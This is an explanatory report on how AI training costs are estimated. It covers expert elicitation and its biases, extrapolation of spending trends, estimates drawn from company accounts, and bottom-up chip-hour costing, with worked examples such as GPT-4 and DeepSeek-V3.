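# Expert elicitation of AI training costs and timelines, and the effect of briefing experts first

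## Why AI training costs have to be estimated, and what expert elicitation is

Training an AI model means adjusting its internal settings, often hundreds of billions of numbers, while specialised chips pass large amounts of text or other data through it. Training the largest models takes thousands of chips and lasts weeks or months. The companies that train these models know roughly what they paid, but governments, investors and academic researchers mostly do not. They want a figure so they can judge, for example, how many organisations could afford to build the next generation of models.

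Expert elicitation is one way to estimate AI training costs. An interviewer asks experts structured questions and turns their answers into a probability distribution, which shows how likely each possible value is. The method dates from the 1960s and 1970s, when analysts used it mainly for decisions about extreme events such as hurricanes (Verdolini, Diaz Anadón and colleagues, *Future Prospects for Energy Technologies*). Most of the experience with using it for technology costs comes from energy, and there is much less for AI training costs.

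### What outsiders can and cannot see

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated costs for 41 models that ranked among the ten largest users of computing power when they came out. Very few developers had reported both the computing they used and the money they spent, so the researchers could check their estimates against developers' own figures for only two models, BLOOM-176B and Meta's OPT-175B, with reported costs of about $3 million and $2 million. Neither was nearly as expensive as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and which they estimated cost $40 million. They thought their estimate for a single model was accurate to within a factor of three or four, or a factor of five where Google had used its own chips, which have no market price because Google does not sell them.

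Company accounts are of limited help in estimating training costs. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a prospectus in October 2026 ahead of selling shares to the public. It reported spending $8.95 billion on compute (computing power) and infrastructure in the first half of the year, including $2.38 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The outlet estimated that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and the company's internal use of Claude. But Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides them between training, research and serving. Readers can therefore work out an upper limit on the company's total training spending, but not the cost of training any one model.

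Developers are also uncertain about future runs. They order computing capacity long before they use it, 12 to 18 months ahead in Anthropic's case. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive said that if he bought $1 trillion of compute starting at the end of 2027 and revenue came to $800 billion, the company would go bankrupt. His uncertainty is about revenue, which limits how large a run a company can pay for.

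The price of compute also changes. The podcaster Dwarkesh (2026), in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, noted that Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 chips. That is roughly twice the spot price (the rate for short-notice rental), which had itself risen 40% since February. Someone inside a company may know the exact contract price of next year's chips but have little idea what the training run after that will cost.

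### What "training cost" can mean

Published figures would disagree even if every cost were known, because people count different things. A hypothetical budget shows how much the figures can differ as a result.

Suppose a company buys a cluster (chips, the servers that hold them and the network that joins them) for $1 billion and expects to use it for five years. The final training run, which produces the released model, occupies the whole cluster for three months, or one twentieth of those five years. The company therefore charges one twentieth of the purchase price, $50 million, to the run as its amortised hardware cost. Electricity adds $5 million. Experiments, failed runs and tests use another three months of cluster time at the same rate, and the researchers' pay over the whole project is $60 million.

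| What counts as the cost | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Final training run: amortised hardware and electricity | $55 million |
| All development compute: amortised hardware and electricity | $110 million |
| All development compute plus research staff | $170 million |
| Purchase of the cluster | $1,000 million |

A newspaper could report any of these figures as the model's cost, and the largest is eighteen times the smallest. The difference comes from two separate choices, which are what work to count and whether to include the full cost of the hardware or only that work's share of it.

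Real estimates differ by similar amounts. Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million in amortised hardware and energy, and that the hardware cost $800 million to buy. Including experiments and other development work raised the amortised hardware cost to about $90 million. To amortise the hardware, they counted the market value that the chips lost during each run, assuming that a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year as better ones arrive. The invented company instead spreads the price evenly over a fixed life. Pricing the same runs at public cloud rental rates gave figures about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues consider amortised cost suitable for studying the economics of training and running models over time, and purchase cost suitable for studying who can afford to enter the field.

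The amount of compute used in development beyond the final training run is uncertain. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2, based on evidence about GPT-3, BLOOM, OPT-175B and Meta's infrastructure. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a later paper from Epoch AI, the research institute where several of the same people work, estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 10%, went to the final runs of released models. Part of the difference is scope, because OpenAI's total includes basic research, synthetic data generation and company-wide experiments, much of which belongs to no single model. Multiplying the cost of a final run by 2.2 would therefore greatly underestimate the cost of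 being a frontier developer. Epoch AI estimated the OpenAI figures from press reports of the company's total spending and its own calculations for each released model.

Whether training costs appear to rise or fall can depend on how they are defined. OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI thought GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop in total, because OpenAI's research and development spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

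Elicitors therefore need to define the cost before they question any expert. Verdolini and colleagues describe an existing rule, the clarity test, which requires a question to name a quantity whose value everyone could agree on after the event. "What will it cost to train the largest model of 2028?" fails this test. A better version specifies the amortised hardware and electricity cost, in 2026 dollars, of the final training run of the costliest model released in 2028. This version passes only in principle, because the developer may never publish the figure. In ordinary discussion, "training cost" on its own usually refers to the final run.

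### How an expert states a distribution

Researchers can estimate the cost of a training run in three broad ways. A top-down forecast starts from an aggregate, such as past growth in cost or a company's total spending, and derives the cost of the run from it. A bottom-up estimate adds up the costs of components, which in the itemised model of Cottier and colleagues are chips, servers, networking, energy and staff. In expert elicitation, experts give their judgement, and they may reason in either of those ways or draw on unpublished information.

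The expert usually answers in percentiles. For example, an expert asked about the cost of the most expensive final training run of 2028 might give a 5th percentile of $400 million, a 50th of $2 billion and a 95th of $10 billion. This means the expert sees a 5% chance that the cost will be below $400 million, a 5% chance that it will exceed $10 billion, and equal chances that it will be above or below $2 billion, the median. The range from $400 million to $10 billion is the 90% interval. Each end is a factor of five from the median, which is natural for a quantity that tends to grow by multiplication.

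An interviewer can also fix a value and ask for a probability, such as the probability that the run costs more than $5 billion. Among the energy elicitations that Verdolini and colleagues list, 46% asked only for percentiles, 36% asked only for probabilities and 18% did both. Asking for percentiles tends to produce ranges that are too narrow, while asking about fixed values can anchor experts to those values and leave the extremes of the distribution unexplored.

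Calibration is how closely the probabilities someone states match how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of ten events and seven of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated on that small sample. Overconfidence is the most common calibration error. If an expert gives 90% intervals for twenty training costs, about eighteen of the intervals should contain the true value. If only eleven do, the intervals were too narrow.

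The evidence that people are overconfident in their estimates is old and fairly consistent, though none of it concerns AI. The statistician O'Hagan, in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), reports that in studies where people gave 95% intervals, as few as 65% of the intervals contained the true value. He cautions that some of these studies used facts from almanacs, such as the lengths of rivers, and that the researchers may have unintentionally picked surprising ones, which would make sensible people look overconfident. But a small exercise he ran suggests that people do have difficulty with high probabilities. He asked some people on his training courses for an upper limit on a taxi journey time that they were 95% sure of, and others for one they were "almost sure" of. The first answers averaged about 90 minutes in both groups, so people seem to have taken 95% to mean little more than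 "very likely".

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they saw beforehand. Suppose an interviewer asks one group of experts whether a 2028 training run will cost more than $1 billion and another group whether it will cost more than $10 billion, then asks every expert for a median estimate. If the groups are alike but their medians average $1.5 billion and $4 billion, the opening question has influenced the estimates.

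O'Hagan tested something close to this over ten courses. He asked participants for the probability that the 2011 census of England and Wales counted more than 8 million Muslims, and the probability that it counted more than 2 million. He randomized which question each person saw first, with about 90 people seeing each order. Those who began with 8 million gave higher probabilities on average to both questions, in all but one course. The participants were course attendees, not specialists in British demography, so the size of the effect may not carry over to experts in their own field. An expert's own first answer can also act as an anchor. Someone who starts with a best guess and then moves outwards to the limits may not move far enough, which O'Hagan suggests is one possible cause of overconfidence.

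### Two disputes: insiders and briefings

One dispute is about whom to ask. Insiders, experts whose jobs give them access to unpublished cost or design data, may know what a developer pays for its chips and how many runs failed. But this may not make them more accurate than a trend line or an itemised estimate. They know one company well but may know its rivals no better than an outsider does, and knowing about the last run helps little in predicting the one after next. Much of the relevant evidence comes from the energy field, including a study of small nuclear reactors.

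The other dispute is about what to tell experts before the questions. A briefing is technical, historical or contextual information that the interviewer supplies beforehand. It can remind experts of facts they would have overlooked and make sure that everyone means the same thing by "cost", but the figures in it can also influence their estimates. This risk is greater if experts form their opinions during the interview instead of reporting ones they already held, because they may rely on what they have just read. Verdolini and colleagues cite the view that elicitation does help experts to form their distributions.

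People who argue about briefings often conflate three effects that can occur separately. For example, the expert described earlier, who gave a median of $2 billion and an interval from $400 million to $10 billion, might read a briefing that mentions a published forecast of $4 billion.

- **A change in width.** After reading the briefing the expert keeps the median at $2 billion and narrows the interval to between $1 billion and $4 billion.
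- **A shift of the median.** The expert moves the median to $3.5 billion, towards the published forecast, and keeps each end of the interval a factor of five away, at $700 million and $17.5 billion.
- **A change in accuracy.** Nobody can read this off the answers. If the run turns out to cost $6 billion, the narrowed interval misses a value that the original one contained, while the shifted median comes closer to the truth than the old one. If it costs $1.5 billion, the narrowed interval was an improvement and the shift did harm.

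One expert's answer to one question proves nothing, and a real test would need many experts and many questions. But the example shows why a narrower interval is not evidence that a briefing worked, because the expert may have learned something or may only feel better informed. A briefing that widens intervals could be more useful than one that narrows them for people who start out overconfident.

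An expert who had never seen the $4 billion forecast, and who trusts its source, should move their estimate some way towards it. Anchoring is harmful when the estimate moves further than the number justifies as evidence. To detect this, a researcher has to vary the number or know the true answer, which is rarely available in AI. Elicitation researchers usually check experts' calibration on questions with known answers and assume that it carries over to questions whose answers are unknown. For the full cost of training a frontier model, they would have almost no questions with known answers to ask.

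## The case for extrapolating from spending trends

A forecaster with no access to a company's books can assume that training costs will keep growing at their past rate. This is the simplest top-down forecast, and it uses data from AI itself rather than results from another industry. Energy researchers use a related tool, the learning curve, which links a technology's cost to the amount built so far.

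The formula is the one for compound interest:

C(t) = C₀ × g^t

Here C₀ is the cost today, g is the factor by which the cost multiplies each year, and t is the number of years ahead. To estimate g, Cottier and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's estimated cost against its release date and fitted a straight line. Growth at a constant rate forms a straight line on such a plot, and the slope gives g. For the amortised hardware and energy cost of the final training runs of models released up to the end of 2023, they estimated g at 2.4 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), which means the cost doubles about every nine months.

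Suppose the most expensive run today costs $100 million. The cost of the most expensive run in later years would then be:

| Years ahead | g = 2.0 | g = 2.4 | g = 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.20 billion | $0.24 billion | $0.29 billion |
| 3 | $0.8 billion | $1.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 5 | $3.2 billion | $8.0 billion | $20.5 billion |

Extrapolating from spending trends has advantages over asking experts. Cottier and colleagues published their data and code, so anyone can repeat the calculation or dispute a step in it. A forecaster can also test the method on past data, for example by fitting the trend to models released before 2021 and comparing its predictions with the costs of later models. Experts can't be tested this way because they already know what has happened since 2021.

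Errors in the individual cost estimates may also have little effect on the estimated growth rate. If every estimate were half the true cost, every point on the plot would be lower by the same distance and the slope would not change. Cottier and colleagues' figures at cloud rental prices were about twice their amortised figures but grew 2.5 times a year, almost the same rate. Changing the assumed depreciation of the chips changed the costs by 10% to 30% on average but did not significantly change the growth rate. An outsider may therefore know fairly well how fast costs are rising without being sure what any one model cost.

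The range of $0.8 billion to $2.4 billion after three years is still too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in g and not the uncertainty in the starting cost, which is a factor of three or four for a typical model. If the two errors are independent, combining them widens the range to roughly $0.4 billion to $6 billion. Most of that width comes from the starting cost, and uncertainty in g would contribute as much only after about seven years. Individual models also scatter widely around the trend line, which accounts for only 58% of the variation in the logarithm of cost.

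### Starting from a company's accounts

A forecaster can also estimate the cost of a single training run from one company's total compute spending. This requires three shares: the share of total spending that goes to research and development, the share of research and development spending that goes to final training runs, and the share of spending on final runs that goes to the largest model.

The totals have become much more reliable. For OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI had to use documents shown to investors that September, which included projections for the last quarter. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, has since reported on leaked audited accounts that the Financial Times independently verified. *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (Jacobs) puts the company's research and development costs at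 $7.81 billion in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025. Of the 2025 amount, it reports that $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, which rents computing capacity to OpenAI.

Anthropic's draft prospectus provides a check on estimates based on press reports. Epoch AI relied on reporting that Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, and inferred from the company's profit margin that serving customers took another $2.7 billion of compute, for a total of $6.8 billion. The actual total was $7.3 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report on the draft prospectus quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The estimate was about 7% too low, which is good for one made from outside the company. But the check covers only the total, so the split between training and serving could still be wrong.

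The first share, the fraction of compute used for research and development, differs between companies and changes over time. At OpenAI it was about three quarters in 2024, according to Epoch AI. By 2025 OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and development and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute went to research, training and internal use in the first half of 2026.

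In theory, developers should spend similar amounts on training and running models. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains that a developer can get better answers either by training a model for longer or by using more compute each time it runs, so it rarely makes sense to spend far more on one than the other. But this argument establishes only the order of magnitude, and shares of one half and three quarters are both consistent with it.

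Accounting differences also make the companies hard to compare. When a cloud company such as Amazon sells access to Claude, Anthropic counts all of the revenue and pays for the compute. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of the revenue from similar sales of its own models and did not pay for the compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. OpenAI's costs therefore excluded some of the compute that served its models, which makes research look like a larger share of its spending than it would under Anthropic's rules.

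Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. Epoch AI repeated the calculation for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their research compute spending to sell shares in Hong Kong. It matched a year of each company's spending to the models released over a year that began one quarter later, because companies pay for a model before they release it. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million in spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

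Three companies of such different sizes all spent most of their research compute on something other than final runs, so the general pattern looks solid, but the exact percentages do not. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose final run Epoch AI could only estimate to have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%. The accounts also give only total research spending, so this top-down method still needs a bottom-up estimate of the cost of the final runs, which Epoch AI based on the computation each model took, the efficiency of the chips and the rental price.

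OpenAI's spending in 2026 can serve as an example. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute this year, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Suppose that half goes to research and development, that final runs take 10% of that half, and that the largest model accounts for half the cost of the final runs:

$50 billion × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = $1.25 billion

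Using MiniMax's 22.6% instead of 10% gives $2.8 billion. The last of the three shares is a pure assumption, and it would be much smaller for a company that releases many models of similar size. An accurate total helps, but the result still depends on three shares that the forecaster has to judge, much as an expert would.

### Choices that change the trend

A fitted growth rate depends on the year in which the data begin. In a hypothetical example, the most expensive run costs $1 million in 2018. The cost quadruples in each of the next two years, to $16 million, then doubles every year to reach $128 million in 2023. A line fitted to all six years gives growth of 2.6 times a year, while a line fitted from 2020 onwards gives 2.0. If the 2023 cost grows at these rates for three more years, it reaches $2.2 billion at the first and $1.0 billion at the second. The second line also fits its data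 perfectly, so its confidence interval would not reflect the earlier slowdown in growth.

Cottier and colleagues tested many of their choices but did not vary the start year. Their growth rate stayed similar when they used the top 3, 5 or 20 models instead of the top 10, but rose to about 3x a year when they left out models trained on Google's own chips. At 3x a year, $100 million becomes $2.7 billion after three years, above the range of $0.8 billion to $2.4 billion. The interval around a growth rate does not include uncertainty about which models belong in the data, and someone has to decide that by judgement.

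Growth rates also differ in recent accounts. OpenAI's research and development spending grew by a factor of 2.5 between 2024 and 2025, close to the published trend, though that figure includes staff costs. Anthropic's compute bill grew by a factor of 3.8 between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

The trend is fitted to the models that used the most compute, which are not always the best ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Over the same period, the compute of the largest models grew about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, one of the larger models, did not clearly outperform its rivals. A government that used the trend to estimate the price of matching the best model would therefore get too high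 a figure.

GPT-5 is the best-known break in the trend. Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text (pre-training), then train it further for particular skills and behaviour (post-training). Until about September 2024, most models used around 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Researchers then found post-training methods that taught models to reason through problems. Epoch AI estimates that these methods could let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

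OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used a smaller one because the methods needed a lot of testing, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and competition was pushing OpenAI to release something soon. People working on the methods at OpenAI could have anticipated this choice, which no trend fitted to data from before 2024 could have predicted. This is one of the better reasons for asking insiders.

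Epoch AI expected the break to be temporary. Post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total budget, and developers could then scale it further only by spending much more overall. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, though it said a shortage of good training data might prevent this.

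### Limits of money and power

Costs can't grow exponentially forever, and the formula doesn't show when the growth will end. If the most expensive run costs $1 billion at the start of 2027 and costs grow 2.4 times a year, it will cost about $14 billion by the start of 2030 and $80 billion by 2032. These are amortised costs, but somebody has to buy the whole cluster. GPT-4's hardware cost about twenty times as much to buy as the amortised cost of its final run. At that ratio, the cluster would cost nearly $280 billion in 2030 and $1.6 trillion in 2032.

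Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion of it in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi. It has promised to spend far more than that on compute over the next decade or so. Forlini (2026) puts the total at up to $567 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites two other totals, at least $518 billion from Reuters and up to $807 billion from MarketWatch, which count different things. The public version of the prospectus leaves Anthropic's own total blank.

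These contracts make continued growth over the next few years more likely, since Anthropic must pay for much of the capacity whether it uses it or not. But they are too small to cover the spending the trend projects for the 2030s. The single cluster projected for 2032 would cost about twice the highest estimate of everything Anthropic has agreed to buy.

Chip supply also leaves some room for growth. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so their compute can grow faster than the total supply for a while as they take a larger share. If they held 40%, for instance, their share could grow at most 2.5-fold, and after that their compute could grow only as fast as the total supply.

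Electricity is another limit. Cottier and colleagues found that the power needed for the largest training clusters grew 2.2 times a year, from about 35 megawatts for Google's Gemini Ultra, and projected that a run would draw 1 gigawatt in 2028. At the same growth rate, a run would draw almost 5 gigawatts in 2030. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) cites a study by Sevilla and colleagues that found a run of that size feasible by 2030, at a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. The largest American power plants have capacities of 3 to 7 gigawatts, so if the trend continued, one training run would need a whole large plant by 2030, and several soon afterwards.

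Belfield uses these projections to argue that if only a handful of companies can afford the largest training runs, governments can regulate the most advanced AI by supervising those companies. He notes that the case would weaken if more compute stopped producing better models, if electrical power proved hard to concentrate in one place, or if better algorithms or training across many sites made huge clusters unnecessary. Any of these could also break the cost trend.

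### Billion-dollar runs by 2027

Cottier and colleagues used their growth rate to project that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They started from GPT-4's training cost of $40 million in March 2023. At the central growth rate, the cost reaches $1 billion in late 2026; at the ends of the interval, it gets there in early 2026 or late 2027.

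Training costs grew at roughly the projected pace for more than two years after GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost around $500 million to train, and expects that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less. Extending the amortised trend from GPT-4 to July 2025 gives about $300 million, or nearly $700 million at cloud rental prices, which start about twice as high. Grok 4's estimated cost falls between the two, but GPT-5 departed from the trend a month later. At the trend rate, costs would double from Grok 4's level to $1 billion in about nine months.

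Developers have the money for a run of that size. If final runs took 10% of what OpenAI's research division paid Microsoft in 2025, those runs cost about $1.1 billion in total. The same calculation for Anthropic's first half of 2026, with final-run shares from 10% to 23%, gives $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion for all its models together. SpaceX stated in its prospectus that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity (quoted in Willison, 2026). A run that used all of that capacity for a month would cost more than $1 billion at the contract price. SpaceX, which now owns the Grok models, was also training Grok 5 at the time, in May 2026.

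A training run costing $1 billion at rental prices therefore looks likely before the start of 2027, and one may already have taken place. However, the projection was for amortised cost, which tends to be about half the rental cost. It is less certain that a run will reach $1 billion by that measure, and outsiders may never be able to confirm whether one has.

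## The case for adding up the parts of a training run

The main advantage of a bottom-up estimate is that anyone can see and correct each assumption. If an expert says that a run cost $100 million, someone who disagrees can only offer another number. If an analyst says that the run took 20 million chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) at $5 each, a reader who knows that the chips rent for $2 can change only the price and get $40 million.

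A bottom-up estimate can also be adjusted easily when a trend breaks. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, and an analyst adding up the parts only had to lower one entry to account for the change.

Adding up the parts also makes mistakes easier to find. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adapts the hardware formula of Cottier and colleagues to estimate the cost of large clusters whose owners had not reported it. It finds that the cost of the leading clusters grew 1.9 times a year, compared with 2.4 times for training runs. It attributes the gap partly to longer runs, which use up more of a cluster's value, and partly to rising staff costs. Staff costs can't explain the gap, because the 2.4 rate covers only hardware and energy. Readers can spot this mistake because Cottier and colleagues state exactly what their figure includes.

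### From the price of a chip to the cost of an hour

Cottier and colleagues start with the price of a single chip. The A100, made by the chip company Nvidia, sold for about $15,000 in 2020. Each chip sits in a server, which adds memory, ordinary processors and the maker's markup. Comparing the price of a whole server with the price of the eight chips in it, they found that the server multiplies the cost of an A100 by 1.66. The network between servers takes about 19% of a cluster's price, so they multiply again by 1.23:

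$15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 ≈ $30,600 per chip

To amortise this price, they first work out what the hardware is worth when training starts. If that is a year after the purchase, the value has fallen by 28%, to about $22,000 per chip. They spread the further loss evenly over the hours of the year at a rate of 32%, a shortcut that slightly overstates the loss on long runs:

$22,000 × 0.32 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ $0.80 per chip-hour

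To estimate the cost of electricity, they multiply the server's rated power by the fraction it draws in practice, an allowance for cooling, and the price of a kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI made a similar calculation for Grok 4, which xAI trained on H100s, the chips that followed the A100. An H100 is rated at 700 watts. Other equipment roughly doubles that, cooling and power conversion add a fifth, and the average draw is about three quarters of the maximum, which gives 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At 13 cents a kilowatt-hour, near the middle of the range Epoch AI assumed, the electricity for one chip-hour costs 17 cents.

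Staff costs take more guesswork to estimate. Cottier and colleagues counted the contributors named on a model's research paper. They assumed that a typical contributor spent 20% of a full-time job on the model, and that a full-time employee cost $330,000 a year in salary, company shares and overheads. They then multiplied the yearly cost by the length of the project. At those values, GPT-4's 284 contributors would cost about $19 million for each year of development.

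They also made a simpler estimate by multiplying chip-hours by the price of renting a chip from a cloud company, which requires no purchase price or electricity bill. They requested quotes from providers and found that customers can negotiate prices well below the public ones, so they used the rate for a three-year commitment. They still expect this method to overestimate costs at the largest developers, which own their chips or rent them under private agreements.

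Each component's share of the cost depends on whether the total covers only the final training run or the model's whole development. Cottier and colleagues calculated the whole development cost for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

| Component | Share of final run's hardware and energy cost (average) | Share of whole development cost (four models) |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 44% | roughly 23–29% |
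| Other server components | 29% | 15–22% |
| Network between servers | 17% | 9–13% |
| Energy | 9% | 2–6% |
| Research and development staff | not counted | 29–49% |

The chips' share in the last column is the 47% to 64% for all hardware minus servers and network. Chips and staff are therefore the largest items, and an error in the electricity price barely changes the total. Without equity, which is hard to value in a private company, the staff share drops to between 19% and 33%. Gemini Ultra's staff share of 49% may be too high, because its paper lists 941 contributors, many of whom probably did very little.

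The hardware split is less exact than the percentages suggest. Cottier and colleagues assumed the same network share for every cluster and based the server share on three price comparisons. They also left out data centre buildings and the purchase of training data. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, servers make up only 60% of the cost of owning a one-gigawatt data centre, though the cost model covers part of the other 40% by counting networking and electricity. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) argues that paying people for writing the training text would cost more than everything else combined. Developers don't pay most of that cost, so an estimate of their spending should leave it out, though it matters to arguments about what they owe.

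### From training compute to dollars

When a developer has published the size of a model but not its chip-hours, an analyst can work out the hours from the amount of calculation:

chip-hours = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600)

Operations are single additions or multiplications. Chip speed is the maximum number of operations a chip can do per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that maximum the run achieves. Chips never reach the maximum, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other.

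DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, makes a good example because the company published both the inputs and the answer. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts) but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, or fragment of text. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. A standard approximation is six operations per active parameter per token:

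6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The H800, the Nvidia chip DeepSeek used, can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 25% utilisation, the run takes 3.7 million chip-hours, which cost $7.4 million at $2 each.

Both the utilisation and the price are guesses. In its estimates for Chinese developers, Epoch AI used 15% to 35% for the utilisation of pre-training and $1.50 to $3.00 for the hourly price, with a 10% chance that the true value lies below each range and a 10% chance that it lies above. The cost of pre-training DeepSeek-V3 then varies as follows:

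| Utilisation | Chip-hours | At $1.50 | At $2.00 | At $3.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6.2 million | $9.2 million | $12.3 million | $18.5 million |
| 25% | 3.7 million | $5.5 million | $7.4 million | $11.1 million |
| 35% | 2.6 million | $4.0 million | $5.3 million | $7.9 million |

The highest figure is almost five times the lowest, but the two inputs are unlikely to both take their worst values. If they vary independently, the cost has an 80% chance of falling between about $5 million and $15 million, with a median of $8.5 million.

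DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, which it priced at $2 each, for a total of $5.3 million. This is near the bottom of the range because DeepSeek achieved about 35% utilisation. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently estimated 2.5 million hours and $2.9 million, against the 2.8 million hours and $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave for all stages of training. The hours differ by about a tenth, so almost all of the gap in dollars comes from the hourly price, which is about $1.16 instead of $2.

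An analyst can easily put the wrong number in the formula. Using all 671 billion parameters instead of the active 37 billion makes the cost 18 times too high. The right chip speed is less obvious. DeepSeek did much of the calculation in an 8-bit format, for which Epoch AI puts the H800's speed about 1.5 times higher. Measured against that speed, the run's utilisation was only 23%, so an analyst who combined the 8-bit speed with the 35% figure would get about a third too few hours.

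### The inputs that only the developer knows

Outsiders have to assume a range for each proprietary input. The last column below is the top of the range divided by the bottom, which shows how much that input alone can change the part of the cost it affects.

| Proprietary input | Range that outsiders assume | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation in pre-training | 15% to 35% | 2.3 |
| Negotiated rental price | $1.50 to $3.00 an hour | 2 |
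| Purchase price of Nvidia chips | half to twice the estimate | 4 |
| Cost to Google of its own chips | a quarter to four times the estimate | 16 |
| Experiments and failed runs | total compute of 1.2 to 4 times the final run | 3.3 |
| Staff time per contributor | 5% to 80% of a full-time job | 16 |

Utilisation has become harder to guess as developers have moved compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from the results. Chips are less busy during this stage because the model spends much of the time generating text. Epoch AI's article on research spending puts this utilisation at 5% to 20% in its main text and 1% to 10% in its appendix. For the same number of operations, the middle of the lower range implies about three times as many chip-hours as the middle of the higher one. This discrepancy mattered little when reinforcement learning was a small part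 of training, but it could dominate the estimate for a model that relies heavily on reinforcement learning.

Prices are most uncertain for Google's chips. Cottier and colleagues estimated that one of them, the TPU v4, cost Google about $2,200 based on manufacturing costs, or $12,100 based on the price of an equally fast Nvidia chip. They used the geometric mean, about $5,200. This is a reasonable compromise between estimates that differ by more than a factor of five, but no other evidence supports it.

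Prices also vary within one company. Tom's Hardware, citing the prospectus, reports that when demand exceeds the capacity Anthropic has ordered in advance, the company buys more at short notice, usually at a higher price per unit. The cost of a run therefore depends partly on which contract the company charges it to.

Estimates of staff time vary widely, but they affect only part of the total cost. Assuming that the average contributor spent 40% of a full-time job on GPT-4, rather than 20%, would double the estimated staff cost. If staff made up 30% of the original total, the total would rise by 30%. Company accounts don't always help narrow the range. For example, Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.

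The range of 1.2 to 4 for experiments and failed runs is based on little evidence. The smaller versions of GPT-3 added at least 14% to the compute used by the main run, and Meta's developers thought OPT-175B cost roughly twice as much in total as its largest run. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many attempts at GPT-3 failed.

### What developers have disclosed

Several developers have published the chip-hours used in their training runs. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists a number of these figures, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives the figure for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

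| Model | Chip-hours | Dollar figure | Dollars per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, all stages | 2.788 million | $5.576 million | 2.00 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | about 1.376 million | about $2.75 million | 2.00 |
| MiniMax-M1, reinforcement learning only | about 0.258 million | $0.53 million | 2.05 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 2.1 million | none | – |
| Apertus-70B | about 6 million | none | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | none | – |

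The three dollar figures all come to about $2 per chip-hour, even though the models come from different organisations. DeepSeek states that it assumed this rental price, so its $5.576 million is an estimate of what renting the chips would have cost, not a record of what the company paid. Disclosures of this kind are good evidence of how many chip-hours a run used, but not of the price per hour.

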